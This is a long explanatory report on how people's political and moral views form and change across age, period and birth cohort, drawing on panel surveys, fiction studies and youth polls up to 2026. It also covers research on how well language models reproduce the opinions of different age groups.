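Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the questions, about 40 percent. On most of the rest, lasting change affected less than 1 percent of people between interviews, and it never exceeded 5 percent. Confidence in the leadership of the executive branch ranked near the top for lasting change, which is unsurprising because a new president took office during the study.

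Their test cannot distinguish careless or mistaken answers from temporary changes, so noisy questions push φ towards 0.5 and can hide real updating. A more serious problem for studying period effects is that the term α absorbs any shift that moves everybody the same distance in the same direction. If all Americans had become more liberal about something by the same small amount and stayed that way, φ would not have changed.

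Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, dealt with part of this. They used the same 183 questions but treated each panel separately, which gave 536 sets of three answers. To each set they fitted six models, four that allowed updating and two that did not. They fitted the models to all three answers rather than only the third, and some models let the average answer shift between interviews. They then compared the best model of each kind, using a standard score that penalises complexity, and called the result inconclusive when the scores were close.

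The 536 comparisons favoured a settled model in 71 percent of cases and an updating model in 16 percent. Among questions that appeared in all three panels, 69 favoured settled dispositions every time and only three, on reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home, favoured updating every time. The gun question is a useful check because a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it. A simpler model, in which nobody updates and the average never moves, fitted 83 percent of the sets acceptably. Population-wide shifts that φ would have missed were therefore not common over those four-year windows.

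The two studies use the same data, so the second shows that the result holds under a different method but adds no evidence from another country or decade. Four years is also a short period. If 1 percent of people permanently changed their minds every two years, and they were different people each time, about 10 percent would have done so after twenty years. That is still far less than most theories of persuasion predict.

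Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change somewhat more likely among younger people, in public behaviour such as churchgoing, and on high-profile issues. The clearest case is gay rights, where answers to all six questions showed lasting change in years when Barack Obama and other leading politicians came out in favour of gay marriage. Support for legalising marijuana also rose in this period, but people rarely changed their answers for good, and Kiley and Vaisey conclude that most of the rise came from cohort replacement, as younger generations took the place of older ones.

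### When opinions harden

If adults seldom change for good, their opinions must form earlier. According to the impressionable-years hypothesis, which the social scientists Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin tested in 1989, people's attitudes are easy to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, then quickly become hard to change. According to the rival increasing-persistence hypothesis, attitudes become gradually harder to change throughout life.

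The GSS panels give some support to both the impressionable-years and increasing-persistence hypotheses. Of the 108 questions with any sign of updating, 22 showed a consistent difference by age, and on 14 of those younger people updated more. For general political views, trust in other people and whether companies should make special efforts to hire women, there was no evidence of updating after age 30, as the impressionable-years hypothesis requires. On government health spending, people over 30 still updated, but less than younger people, which fits increasing persistence better. On the remaining eight of the 22 questions, older people updated more. For example, they were more likely to make lasting changes in their views on whether ageing parents should live with their children, probably because the question had begun to affect them.

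On abortion, race and gender roles, most people seem to have settled views by 18, when they first become eligible for the survey.

Sociologists who accept that adults' attitudes are stable still disagree about why. Some think early experience fixes people's outlook. Others think adults' attitudes last because they keep the same job, spouse and friends from year to year, and that their politics would change if these did. If the second group is right, a cohort's distinctive attitudes could fade as its members take up the same jobs and family roles as their parents.

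In *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, Keskintürk (2024) used four household panels from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, lasting 11 to 36 years, to study six events: marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. For each event, he compared the change in people's answers with the change over the same years among similar people who had not yet been through it. This removes the effect of anything that moved both groups equally, such as an election.

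Across 40 political measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1, the median effect of an event was 0.01. Of the 240 combinations of event and measure, 43 were statistically significant, compared with about 12 expected by chance, so some effects are probably real, though mostly tiny. The main exception was starting work, after which people's views on immigration moved by 0.08 to 0.10, usually in a conservative direction, and their trust in others fell. Among people who started work earlier than usual, the changes were larger, at 0.23 for trust. Keskintürk suspects that these changes reflect growing up more than employment.

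His results favour early experience, though they don't prove it. An event that pushes some people left and others right would show an average effect of zero. He also found that about a third of the individual paths he measured shifted by more than a quarter of the scale over the years. Some of that movement is error in the answers, and his six events don't explain the rest.

These findings suggest that someone born in 2010 may already hold views on abortion or gender roles close to those they will hold at fifty. Their trust in strangers and views on immigration could well shift in their first years of work. A difference between today's sixteen-year-olds and their parents would therefore be more likely to last on abortion or gender roles than on trust or immigration.

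### New authors in fiction

Survey findings may not carry over to writing, though, because writers might pick up new subjects and styles throughout their careers even if their opinions stay the same. *Latent Structures of Intertextuality in French Fiction* (2024) reports that novels most closely resemble other novels published in the same year, which looks like a period effect. It also reports a smaller resemblance to books from about thirty years earlier, which its researchers connect with what the novelists read when they were young.

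In *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022) studied 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and calculates how much of each book belongs to each group. One group, which includes "trail", "ranch" and "cattle", evidently represents Westerns. For 5,572 books by authors who had lived and worked in the United States, they tested whether the author's year of birth or the year of publication better explained how prominent each topic was. Birth year was the better explanation for 54.7 percent of the variation that time could explain.

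Books have the same arithmetic problem as surveys, since an author's age is the publication year minus the birth year. The researchers therefore also treated authors as a panel, tracking how they changed from one book to the next in 10,355 works by people with at least three dated books. Authors changed during their careers, but the pace of change fell steeply with age.

The relative importance of birth year and publication year varied greatly by topic. The study's supplement gives each topic a score that is higher when birth year matters more. Fiction about war, mostly the Second World War, scores 0.05 because writers of all ages began writing about it at once. Horse-drawn transport scores 0.94 because writers who grew up with horses kept putting them in their books, while younger writers didn't. Time explains only a modest part of the difference between individual books, 24 percent for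 late twentieth-century crime fiction and under 10 percent for most topics.

*Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, a preprint on more than 23,000 English-language books, also finds that cohort turnover outweighs individual change. It splits the change in each topic into new authors arriving, old authors stopping, and authors altering their habits in mid-career. Arrivals counted for almost twice as much as departures, but simulations showed that this ratio arises because some careers are much longer than others, so it may not hold for forum posts. Freezing an archive stops arrivals completely, so the archive misses any later change that new authors bring.

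Novelists are an unusual group, and a writer can change topics, for example by dropping horses from her novels, without changing her values. Still, the fiction results agree with those from the GSS panels, which are a very different kind of data. Underwood and colleagues write that the early experiences that form a cohort "leave few traces in the historical record", because people have them years before they publish anything. This applies directly to the teenagers missing from the training text.

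### The trouble with generational labels

None of this evidence supports dividing people into Millennials, Gen Z and so on. The sociologist Karl Mannheim, whose 1928 essay shaped later thinking about generations, used the term "generation units" for writers, artists and political figures who consciously took up new ways of doing things. According to History News Network, he was not interested in trends among the wider population. Marketers have since stretched the idea to cover everyone born in the same fifteen or eighteen years.

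The economist John Quiggin has criticised generational talk since 2000. In *Pew quits the generation game* (John Q, 2023), he objects that it hides the more durable divisions of race, class and gender. Blaming "baby boomers" for ruining America, he points out, puts Donald Trump in the same group as a 60-year-old black woman who cleans one of his hotels for the minimum wage. He also thinks much of it merely repeats old complaints about immoral youth and rigid old age, which are claims about age effects.

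In 2023 Pew Research Center, which had done much to popularise generational labels such as "Millennial", stopped using them by default. It now compares generations only when it has data on each at the same age, so it compares today's young adults with earlier young adults rather than with today's older people. It also tries to control for other influences. It can't use most of its older surveys for these comparisons, because it did them by telephone and its tests showed that people often answer differently online. The labels also don't match how many people see themselves. In a 2015 Pew survey, only 40 percent of the adults classed as Millennials thought of themselves as part of that generation.

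"Gen Z" usually means people born from 1997 to 2012, a range too broad for questions about the archive. Its oldest members could have written publicly for about twelve years before the cutoff, and its youngest not at all. Pew suggests grouping people by decade of birth or by their age at an important event or invention, and sorting them by age on 30 November 2022 follows that advice. But members of such a group may have little in common beyond their position relative to the archive.

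Pew cautions that part of any gap between young and old Americans may come from who is in each group, because young Americans are more racially and ethnically diverse and race is linked to some political views. Such a difference won't fade with age, though it isn't a cohort effect in the usual sense. A developer using an old archive could partly make up for it by giving more weight to writing by older people from the same ethnic groups, but reweighting can't make up for experiences that no earlier writer had.

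### How an old corpus goes out of date

If people keep changing their views, text from 2022 becomes a worse guide to everyone who wrote it. A fifty-year-old's posts from 2015 may no longer express what she thinks. In that case, developers would need new data from people of all ages, not just the young.

If people's dispositions settle early in life, the corpus stays a fair record of its older writers for as long as they live. Change then comes from new cohorts, and no amount of text from earlier writers will show it. As new cohorts replace older ones, the corpus becomes less like the living population every year.

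The GSS results suggest that public opinion shifts on some subjects because people change their minds, and on others because newcomers hold different views. An archive closed in 2006 and consulted in 2014 would have misstated many of its own writers' views on gay marriage, because they had changed their minds. On marijuana, it would have been about right for its writers but wrong for the country, because it lacked the newcomers who moved the average. Views about chatbots will probably change the way views on gay marriage did, since the subject has been prominent and shifting since late 2022. In that case, the old text is out of date for all ages.

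Someone who was 16 at the cutoff may have left two or three years of posts in the archive, but opinions on general politics still change permanently at that age. Her posts on that subject are weaker evidence of what she thinks at 30 than her mother's posts are of what her mother thinks at 60. Posts on subjects where people form lasting opinions before 18 are better evidence, though there are few of them.

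Settled dispositions would preserve a difference between cohorts but wouldn't create one. Surveys are needed to find out whether people born after 2009 think differently, and the GSS panels can't be used for this because they start at age 18. Because many views change little after that age, Kiley and Vaisey infer that they form earlier. They call for more studies that follow adolescents over time, which are rare.

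## What surveys of the youngest adults and teenagers show

Most polls of "young people" sample adults who could already write online before ChatGPT. In a poll of 18- to 29-year-olds taken at the end of 2026, respondents aged 22 or over were already adults at the cutoff, and they make up eight of the twelve years of age covered. In a poll of 18- to 34-year-olds, they make up thirteen of seventeen. The people in these polls left some writing in the archive, though the youngest left only what they thought at 13 or 14, so the polls are indirect evidence about people who left none.

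### Party choice in three Yale polls

In April 2025 the Yale Youth Poll, which Yale undergraduates run, asked registered voters which party they would support in the 2026 elections for Congress. Voters aged 18 to 21 favoured Republicans by 11.7 points, while those aged 22 to 29 favoured Democrats by 6.4, according to Yale Daily News' *Yale Youth Poll reveals deep nationwide splits on protester deportations, institutional neutrality* (2025).

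Two more waves followed, in autumn 2025 and March 2026. For the autumn wave, beSpacific's *Fall 2025 Yale Youth Poll. Full results and toplines* (2025) gives the sample, and New India Abroad's *Young Americans sour on Trump, slam ‘Big Beautiful Bill,’ split on Israel* (2025) gives the party leads. For the March wave, Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026) gives the sample, and Latina Lista's *The Generation That’s About to Change Everything* (2026) gives the leads. A minus sign in the table means a Republican lead.

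| Wave | Registered voters | Stated margin, all / young | Democratic lead, youngest group | Democratic lead, next group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 April 2025 | 4,100, of whom 2,025 aged 18–29 | ±1.9 / ±1.8 | −11.7 (18–21) | +6.4 (22–29) |
| Autumn 2025 | 3,426, of whom 1,706 aged 18–34 | ±1.7 / ±2.4 | +15 (18–22) | +16 (23–29) |
| 9–23 March 2026 | 3,429, of whom 2,008 aged 18–34 | ±1.4 / ±2.0 | +23 (18–22) | +30 (23–29) |

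The gap between the two groups went from 18 points to 1 and then to 7. Sampling error alone probably didn't produce the 18-point gap. The stated margins apply to the whole sample or to all the young voters, and the margin for a subgroup is larger. If a third of the young voters in April 2025 were 18 to 21, there were about 675 of them, and the textbook formula gives a margin of roughly 7 points on a party's lead in that group. The margin on the gap between the two groups would be about 9 points, half the gap Yale measured. But the formula ignores other errors, such as a poll attracting an unusual set of 18-year-olds.

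YPulse's *New data shows a huge partisan split*, an item on a market-research newsfeed, reports how experts explained the political gap between older and younger members of Gen Z. The older members reached voting age during Donald Trump's first presidency and the Black Lives Matter protests, while the younger ones grew up during the pandemic, became adults under Joe Biden and saw Trump as a rebel. This cohort explanation relies on experiences that stayed the same, but opinions of Trump changed and the gap had nearly closed by the autumn. New India Abroad reports that 18- to 21-year-olds narrowly approved of his performance in the spring, and that by the autumn 18- to 22-year-olds disapproved by 30 points.

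In Yale's March 2026 survey, 52 percent of 18- to 22-year-olds, 58 percent of 23- to 29-year-olds and 62 percent of 30- to 34-year-olds planned to vote Democratic. Yale warned that its youngest group contained relatively many men, which made it hard to tell whether the gap between younger and older Gen Z voters was meaningful. The youngest group was also more likely to answer "don't know".

Men under 23 may still differ from slightly older men. Between the autumn and spring waves, Democratic support rose by 14 points among men aged 23 to 29 and fell by 1 point among men aged 18 to 22, according to Political Wire (2026). The younger group probably included about 300 men, so the margin of error on that 1-point fall is around 8 points, and their support could have risen or fallen by several points. Ideology varied little by age. In March, 50 percent of 18- to 22-year-olds called themselves liberal,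 compared with 51 percent of 23- to 29-year-olds and 54 percent of 30- to 34-year-olds.

### The midterm vote of November 2026

CIRCLE, a research centre on youth civic engagement at Tufts University, first estimated that voters under 30 backed Democratic House candidates by 71 to 25 percent. Its *The Youth Vote in 2026* (2026) took this figure from the Voter Poll by the survey company SSRS. The split was 73 to 25 in updated results. UA.News' *73% of young voters backed Democrats in House elections* (2026) reports that SSRS surveyed 81,290 midterm voters of all ages from 19 October to 3 November, with a stated margin of 0.5 points. IBTimes UK's *Trump Suffers Midterm Blow as 70% of Young Women Vote Democrat* (2026) reports that CIRCLE later found a split of 66 to 31 using preliminary data from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

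The Democratic lead is 48 points in one source and 35 in the other. The half-point margin covers only random sampling error across the whole sample, so it doesn't show how much two surveys of young people can differ.

Both figures are far above those for 2024. KJZZ's *See how Latinos, young voters and other demographic groups* (2026) puts the swing at 34 points. John Della Volpe, who directs Harvard's youth polling, said in NHPR's *How Gen Z voters helped fuel a blue wave for Democrats* (2026) that this year's young people had "a different set of experiences" from those of two or four years earlier. That is true of some of them, but newcomers can't account for much of the swing, because only two of the twelve birth years in the under-30 group change in two years. If the newcomers were 20 points more Democratic than the people who turned 30, the Democratic share would rise by about 3 points,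 but it rose by about 17.

Turnout accounts for more of the shift toward Democrats than vote switching does. Among young people who voted Democratic in 2026, 33 percent had not voted in 2024 and only 11 percent had voted for Trump, according to KPBS's *Turnout fueled historic midterm shift toward Democrats among young voters* (2026). A third of young people who voted for Trump in 2024 stayed home in 2026. Overall turnout among 18- to 29-year-olds was 27 percent, according to a CIRCLE researcher in The Moderate Voice's *Young people turned out in near-record numbers for the 2026 midterms* (2026), so the election result reflects the choices of about a quarter of them.

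The 2018 midterm, also held under Trump, allows a comparison with voters of the same age. CIRCLE's figures show under-30s favouring Democrats by 35 points that year, while *The Gen Z Midterm Vote and What It Means* (Deckman, 2026) gives a margin of 49. The range of estimates is nearly identical for the 2026 group, though people born in two-thirds of that group's birth years were too young to vote in 2018. Young voters therefore don't need to have been born after 2000 to lean this way when Trump is president.

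Youth alone doesn't explain these votes either, because the under-30s split 49 to 48 in 2000. Those people were 44 to 55 in 2026, when voters aged 45 to 64 also split 49 to 48. This is consistent with a lasting cohort difference, although two elections and mismatched age bands are thin evidence. Young people's votes have been just as changeable elsewhere. In exit polls by the German firm Infratest dimap, the Greens won about a third of the under-25s in the 2019 European election and 11 percent in 2024. In the 2025 national election, the Left party came first among 18- to 24-year-olds. A description of the "values of German youth" based on any one of these elections would have been wrong by the next.

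### Changed minds and low trust

*Two-Thirds of Youth Have Shifted their Political Views in Recent Years* (Burnham, Maskara and colleagues, 2026) reports on a CIRCLE survey of 5,549 adults aged 18 to 29, conducted from 26 January to 12 February 2026 with a modelled margin of error of 2.5 points. A third said their views had mostly stayed the same, while 28 percent said they had moved left, 15 percent right, 13 percent towards the centre and 11 percent in some other way.

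People remember their past opinions badly, and "in recent years" could mean one year or six, so these self-reports are much weaker evidence of change than a panel survey. Respondents who cared most about racism and abortion were the most likely to say their views hadn't changed, which fits the General Social Survey panels, where views on race and abortion settled early.

Harvard's Institute of Politics has polled 18- to 29-year-olds since 2000, and its recent waves are bleak about government:

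- In the wave of 3 to 7 November 2025, with 2,040 people, 64 percent called American democracy either in trouble or already failed, according to Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025).
- In spring 2026, with over 2,000 people, 15 percent trusted the government to do the right thing all or most of the time, the lowest share the poll has recorded. Selker (2026), in *Just 13% of youth feel America is headed in the right direction*, adds that half felt they had no say in what the government does, 15 points more than in 2017.
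- In autumn 2026, with 1,296 people, one in three trusted the coming election to be fair and accurate, according to WAMC's *Harvard poll finds young adults are frustrated but not motivated to vote* (2026).

By the textbook formula, samples of 2,040 and 1,296 people have margins of at least 2.2 and 2.7 points.

Harvard interviews nobody over 29, so its figures allow comparison with earlier people of the same age but not with older people. The share who felt hopeful about the country fell from 55 percent in 2021 to about 25 percent in 2026. Over that time, new people replaced five of the twelve birth years surveyed. For newcomers alone to cause a 30-point fall, the share of them who were hopeful would have to be about 70 points lower than among the people they replaced. Most of the fall must therefore come from people who changed their minds.

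The gloom isn't only a reaction to Trump. In *Disillusion runs deep among young Americans* (Harvard Gazette, 2026), Della Volpe said that 9 percent thought the country was heading in the right direction in spring 2024, under Biden, the same share as in autumn 2026. Views still differ widely by party. In November 2025, 58 percent of young Republicans described American democracy as healthy or somewhat functioning, compared with 18 percent of young Democrats.

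Answers to a question about values changed less than answers about current performance. The share who called it important that the United States is a democracy fell from 78 percent in 2021 to 72 percent in 2025. It fell by 1 point among Democrats, 1 point among independents and 7 points among Republicans. These declines are too small to average 6 points, so part of the overall fall probably comes from a change in the sample's party mix, with more independents, the group least likely to call it important.

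Distrust doesn't seem to make young people more willing to let a president ignore the law. In Yale's April 2025 poll, 75.7 percent of voters under 30 said the president should have to obey court rulings, compared with 67.4 percent of all voters. In March 2026, 75 percent of voters under 35 considered the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity dangerous, compared with 57 percent of all voters.

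### Israel and Gaza

The widest age gap on a moral question is about Israel. In Yale's March 2026 poll, 54 percent of voters aged 18 to 34 agreed that "Israel is an apartheid state", compared with 34 percent of all voters. The 34 percent includes those younger voters, so if under-35s are a quarter of the electorate, about 27 percent of older voters agreed. Agreement fell steadily with age. Between 30 and 40 percent of voters took neither side on each of the six statements about Israel that Yale tested.

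In April 2025, 78.7 percent of voters under 30 opposed deporting international students who had joined protests against the war in Gaza, compared with 62.4 percent of all voters. In Harvard's spring 2026 poll, 46 percent of respondents called the relationship with Israel a burden to the United States.

Part of the gap between younger and older Americans predates the war. In March 2022, Pew Research Center found that 61 percent of American adults under 30 viewed the Palestinian people favourably and 56 percent viewed the Israeli people favourably, while older adults were clearly warmer towards Israelis. Young people's views have hardened since. The Buckley Institute, a conservative-leaning group at Yale, surveyed 803 American undergraduates from 5 to 14 September 2026, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The Israeli news site Davar reports that 38 percent considered Palestine the better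 ally of the United States and 25 percent Israel. A year earlier, the figures were 33 and 29 percent.

Yale measured hostility to Jews separately from criticism of a government. It asked about three statements that researchers commonly consider antisemitic, such as that Jews in the United States have too much power. Ten percent of voters aged 18 to 34 agreed with all three, compared with 2 percent of those aged 65 and over. The Argument's *Who are America's biggest antisemites?* breaks down Yale's data by ideology. Among young people, 41 percent agreed with at least one statement, compared with 32 percent of young liberals, and those who called themselves extremely conservative agreed most often. So a model that associated "young" with "left-wing" and inferred both attitudes from that would get young people's hostility to Jews wrong.

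The war began in October 2023, so an archive that stops in November 2022 contains no opinions about it from people of any age.

### Political violence and free speech

Harvard's November 2025 poll summary says that most young Americans reject political violence, but a "meaningful minority" would tolerate it in some circumstances. It links that tolerance to money troubles, distrust of institutions and isolation more than to ideology. The poll had no older respondents, so it can't show whether this minority is larger among the young.

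In a March 2026 Yale survey of voters of all ages, 83 percent said that beating someone up over politics counts as political violence, 57 percent said so of trying to get someone fired for their views, and 30 percent said so of calling opponents "fascist." Voters under 35 were generally less likely than older voters to count non-physical acts, which runs against the familiar complaint that young people treat words as violence. These answers show how voters define the term and don't measure whether they approve of the acts.

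The Buckley Institute's figures point the other way. Davar reports that 66 percent of the undergraduates thought the First Amendment protects hate speech, but 45 percent thought physical violence against it could be justified, 46 percent supported shouting speakers down and 40 percent would make offensive speech a crime. Many of them evidently know the law and disagree with it. The survey covers only students, a minority of people their age, and has no comparison group of older adults. Questions about whether something can be justified also tend to get high agreement when they don't describe a case.

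In April 2025, voters under 30 supported universities publishing statements on political and social issues by 48.9 to 42.9 percent, while voters over 30 opposed it by 13 points. People who are at university, or have just left, may care about this for reasons that fade over time.

### Gender roles and sexual ethics

In autumn 2025, Yale tested frequent press reports that young men are returning to traditional ideas about gender by asking voters whether men or women should take the lead in earning money, housework and childcare. Most voters gave egalitarian answers, and those aged 18 to 22 were slightly more likely than the whole electorate to give conservative ones. Responses to statements that circulate in the "manosphere", a loose network of online communities about masculinity, did not differ substantially by age. For example, young voters were about as likely as everyone else to agree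 that men have it worse than women these days.

A much longer record comes from Monitoring the Future, a University of Michigan survey that has questioned American 12th-graders, who are 17 or 18, every year since 1975. Because respondents are always the same age, any change between years must be a period or cohort effect. The sociologists Joanna Pepin and David Cotter used the survey in *Separating Spheres?* (2018). The share of 12th-graders who agreed that families do best when the man earns the money and the woman looks after the home rose from 42 percent in 1994 to 58 percent in 2014. Over the same period, 12th-graders continued to support equal opportunities for women at work.

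People who were in 12th grade in 2014 are about 30 now and had years to write online before the cutoff. If the mild conservatism of the youngest voters in Yale's survey continues this trend, pre-2022 text already contains some of it.

The best evidence on sexual ethics also concerns older cohorts. In a 2015 article, Jean Twenge, Ryne Sherman and Brooke Wells analysed General Social Survey data on 33,380 American adults. The share who said that sex before marriage is "not wrong at all" rose from 29 percent in the early 1970s to 58 percent in 2010–12. They attributed the rise mainly to birth cohort, though that attribution depends on their model's assumptions. The most accepting cohort in their data was born between 1982 and 1999, so its members could write online for years before the cutoff.

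Polls of people born later mostly measure moral opinion only indirectly. In April 2025, young voters were more supportive than the general public of transition-related healthcare for teenagers and of transgender athletes in youth sport. In March 2026, voters under 35 were more than 10 percentage points more likely than the overall population to choose abortion and the acceptance of gay and transgender people as priorities. But people on either side of an issue can consider it a priority, so the second result is a poor measure of moral opinion.

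### Young men and young women

Many stories about a generation gap are actually about a gap between the sexes. CIRCLE's *In Shift From 2024, Young Men, White Youth, Non-College Youth* (2026) reports that among voters under 30, the Democratic share of the midterm vote was 77 percent for women and 65 percent for men. In the NORC data, the shares were 70 and 59 percent. The gap is similar in both sources, at 12 and 11 points, though the Democratic shares are lower in the NORC data.

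The same gap exists among older people. In the SSRS poll, 59 percent of women of all ages voted Democratic, as did about half of men, judging by the party's 2-point lead among them. That gap of about 9 points is only slightly smaller than the one among the young. The difference between the under-30s and the over-65s, who split 47 to 51, is more than twice as large as either gap between women and men.

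Estimates of young men's support for Trump in 2024 also vary by source. CIRCLE cites 56 percent from AP VoteCast, while Deckman cites 46 percent from Pew's study of confirmed voters. In the November 2026 exit poll that Deckman uses, men under 30 favoured Democrats by about two to one. She adds that since Trump's re-election young men have become hardly more likely to call themselves conservative or religious, and that they don't attend services more often.

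In CIRCLE's early 2026 survey, 40 percent of young women and 26 percent of young men said their views had stayed the same. More women said they had moved left than right (31 versus 9 percent), while men split almost evenly (22 versus 21 percent).

Men and women differ in their views on gender roles at every age. In a September 2025 poll by The 19th News and SurveyMonkey (2025), about six in ten men and four in ten women said society would benefit from a return to traditional roles. That gap of about 20 points is much bigger than the slight age difference Yale found on its own questions about such roles.

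Yale found that young men and young women had about the same number of close friends and were about equally likely to have someone to rely on.

The size of the political gap varies by country. In South Korea's presidential election of March 2022, 59 percent of men under 30 and 34 percent of women under 30 voted for the conservative Yoon Suk Yeol, according to the broadcasters' joint exit poll. That gap is about twice the American one. In Britain, King's College London's *Deepening divides or growing understanding?* (2025) reports that a third of the public perceive tension between men and women, far fewer than perceive it in other social divisions. Most think young men and women have more in common than divides them, though young women are less sure of this.

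### People under 18

The International Civic and Citizenship Education Study tests and surveys eighth-graders, most of them about 14. Its 2022 round covered about 82,000 pupils in 22 countries, not including the United States. Girls supported gender equality more strongly than boys, as they had in earlier rounds, so this gap appears well before voting age. These pupils were about 14 at the cutoff, so they could have written a little before it. Nearly all of them answered before ChatGPT existed.

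Germany's Shell Youth Study interviewed 2,509 people aged 12 to 25 in early 2024. About three-quarters were satisfied with how democracy works in their country, which suggests that the despair in Harvard's polls is specific to young Americans rather than common to their generation. About a quarter of the young men and a tenth of the young women placed themselves on the political right.

In the 2022 Monitoring the Future survey, roughly a quarter of 12th-grade boys called themselves conservative and 13 percent liberal, while 30 percent of the girls called themselves liberal and 12 percent conservative. The political divide between today's young men and women already existed in school before the cutoff, so chatbots cannot have caused it.

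School surveys have their own weaknesses. Pupils answer in classrooms, sometimes carelessly, and a question that makes sense to an adult may mean little to a 13-year-old. The surveys also miss absent pupils and dropouts.

### Age, period or cohort

None of these polls interviews the same young people twice, so every grade below is based on comparisons between different samples, how fast the figures changed, and what panel studies of adults have shown about similar subjects.

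| Difference | Grade | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swings in young people's party choice | Period | Too fast for new voters to cause |
| Low trust in government and elections | Period | People of the same ages were far more hopeful in 2021 |
| Slightly weaker attachment to democracy | Undetermined | A small change, and the party mix may explain part of it |
| More criticism of Israel | Undetermined, perhaps cohort | The age gap predates the war, but opinion is still moving |
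| Narrower idea of political violence | Undetermined | A single wave of one poll |
| Support for force against hate speech | Undetermined | No comparison with older adults |
| Support for political statements by universities | Probably age | The young have closer ties to universities |
| More traditional view of family roles | Perhaps cohort | 12th-graders changed between 1994 and 2014 |
| More acceptance of sex before marriage | Cohort, up to people born in 1999 | The rise followed birth year more than survey year |
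| Belief that men have it worse | No age gap | Young voters match the electorate |
| Young women more Democratic than young men | Undetermined | A similar gap exists at older ages |

The argument about the archive depends on differences that last and that are missing from older writing. Differences over family roles and sexual ethics are the most likely to last, but the people whose views changed were old enough to write before the cutoff. The difference over Israel is the most likely to be new. If people who were 15 to 20 when the war began keep the views they formed then, their difference from older adults will last beyond the war, and collecting more pre-2022 text won't capture it.

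Surveys have collected almost no data on people who were under 13 at the cutoff. The next round of the international civics study is due in 2027, when nearly all its eighth-graders will belong to this group. In 2028, this group will make up most of Monitoring the Future's 12th-graders for the first time. Yale's experience in 2025 suggests waiting for several waves before trusting the first result.

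## How well language models reproduce young people's views

Comparisons with opinion surveys have so far shown language models misrepresenting old people more than young ones, although one would expect a model to misrepresent people who wrote little of its training text.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 multiple-choice questions that Pew Research Center had asked Americans between 2017 and 2021. For each question, the researchers treated the probabilities a model gave to the answers like percentages in a poll and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, including four age bands. The groups that every model matched poorly included people aged 65 and over, widowed people, and people who often attend religious services.

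### Measuring the gap between a model and a survey

Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to compare two sets of percentages, as did several later studies. It measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. Suppose a survey asks whether people agree that a school should never read its pupils' private messages, and two models predict the answers. The figures in this example are invented.

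| | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Prediction A | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Prediction B | 30% | 30% | 40% |

Both predictions take 20 percentage points away from "agree". Prediction A puts them one step away, a distance of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and prediction B puts them two steps away, a distance of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The largest possible distance on a three-option scale is 2, when everybody moves from one end to the other, so dividing by 2 gives normalised distances of 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B. A measure that only counted misplaced people would give both predictions the same score.

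In general, for K evenly spaced options,

$$W(p,q)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\left|F_p(j)-F_q(j)\right|$$

where F(j) is the share of people who choose option j or an earlier one. For prediction B those shares are 0.3 and 0.6, compared with 0.5 and 0.8 in the survey, so W = (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.20.

Santurkar and colleagues subtracted this distance from 1 and averaged the result over all the questions, so a score of 1 means a perfect match. All 60 of their groups were closer to the overall American population than any of the nine models was. A model can therefore be closer to young people's views than to old people's and still match both poorly.

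### Models lean young

Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024), in *The Generation Gap*, looked at age directly. They used the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, an international survey, which interviewed about 94,000 people between 2017 and 2022. They sorted respondents into six age bands: 18–24, 25–34, 35–44, 45–54, 55–64 and 65 or over. They gave the survey's questions to six models, including ChatGPT. Because small changes in a prompt can change a model's answer, they wrote eight versions of each question, varying the wording or the order of its parts. On 95.5 percent of the questions, more than half of the versions produced the same answer or neighbouring ones, and the researchers averaged the answers to all eight.

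The questions fall into thirteen categories, such as religious values. For each category, Liu and colleagues compressed the model's average answers, and those of each age band in each country, into three numbers each, then measured the straight-line distance between the model and each band. They ranked each country's six bands from nearest to farthest, fitted a line through the ranks and used its slope as their trend coefficient. If the 18–24s are nearest to the model and distance increases with age, the ranks run from 1 to 6 and the slope is 1. The opposite order gives −1, and a model with no leaning toward younger or older people scores near 0.

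In the United States and China, the models' answers were generally closer to those of younger people, with a few exceptions in each country, such as on questions about happiness and well-being. The pattern was weaker in Ethiopia and Nigeria.

Ranks don't show how large the differences are. If a model's distances from the six bands rose from 5.00 to 5.05 in steps of 0.01, the slope would still be 1, although the model would be almost equally far from everyone. A positive coefficient therefore shows which age group is nearest, but that group may still be far from the model. On one question in Liu and colleagues' paper, ChatGPT's answer lies well outside the range of all six bands. They suspect that training on human preferences pushes models to extremes.

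*SocioBench* (2025) reports how accurately models predict answers to the long-running International Social Survey Programme, by age group. On questions about the environment, OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted 38.0 percent of answers correctly for people aged 18 to 25 and 37.6 percent for people over 65. On family questions, it predicted 38.6 percent correctly for the youngest group and 37.0 percent for the next youngest. The stated spread around these figures is 8 to 10 points, so the differences mean little, but these results show no sign that models do worse on the young.

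The young people whom models resemble in all these studies were already adults at the training cutoff and had at least five years to write publicly before it. The studies show that models represent the youngest writers in the archive fairly well compared with older people, but they don't measure how well models represent people too young to have contributed to it.

### Who supplies the ratings

Language models may lean towards young people's views partly because of pretraining, since young people wrote much of the old web. In tests by Santurkar and colleagues, even base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, matched the views of people over 65 poorly.

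The people who rate answers during post-training are another possible source. OpenAI described its raters in a 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They were mostly young, many had college degrees, and almost none were 65 or over. About three quarters of the 19 who answered a demographic survey were under 35.

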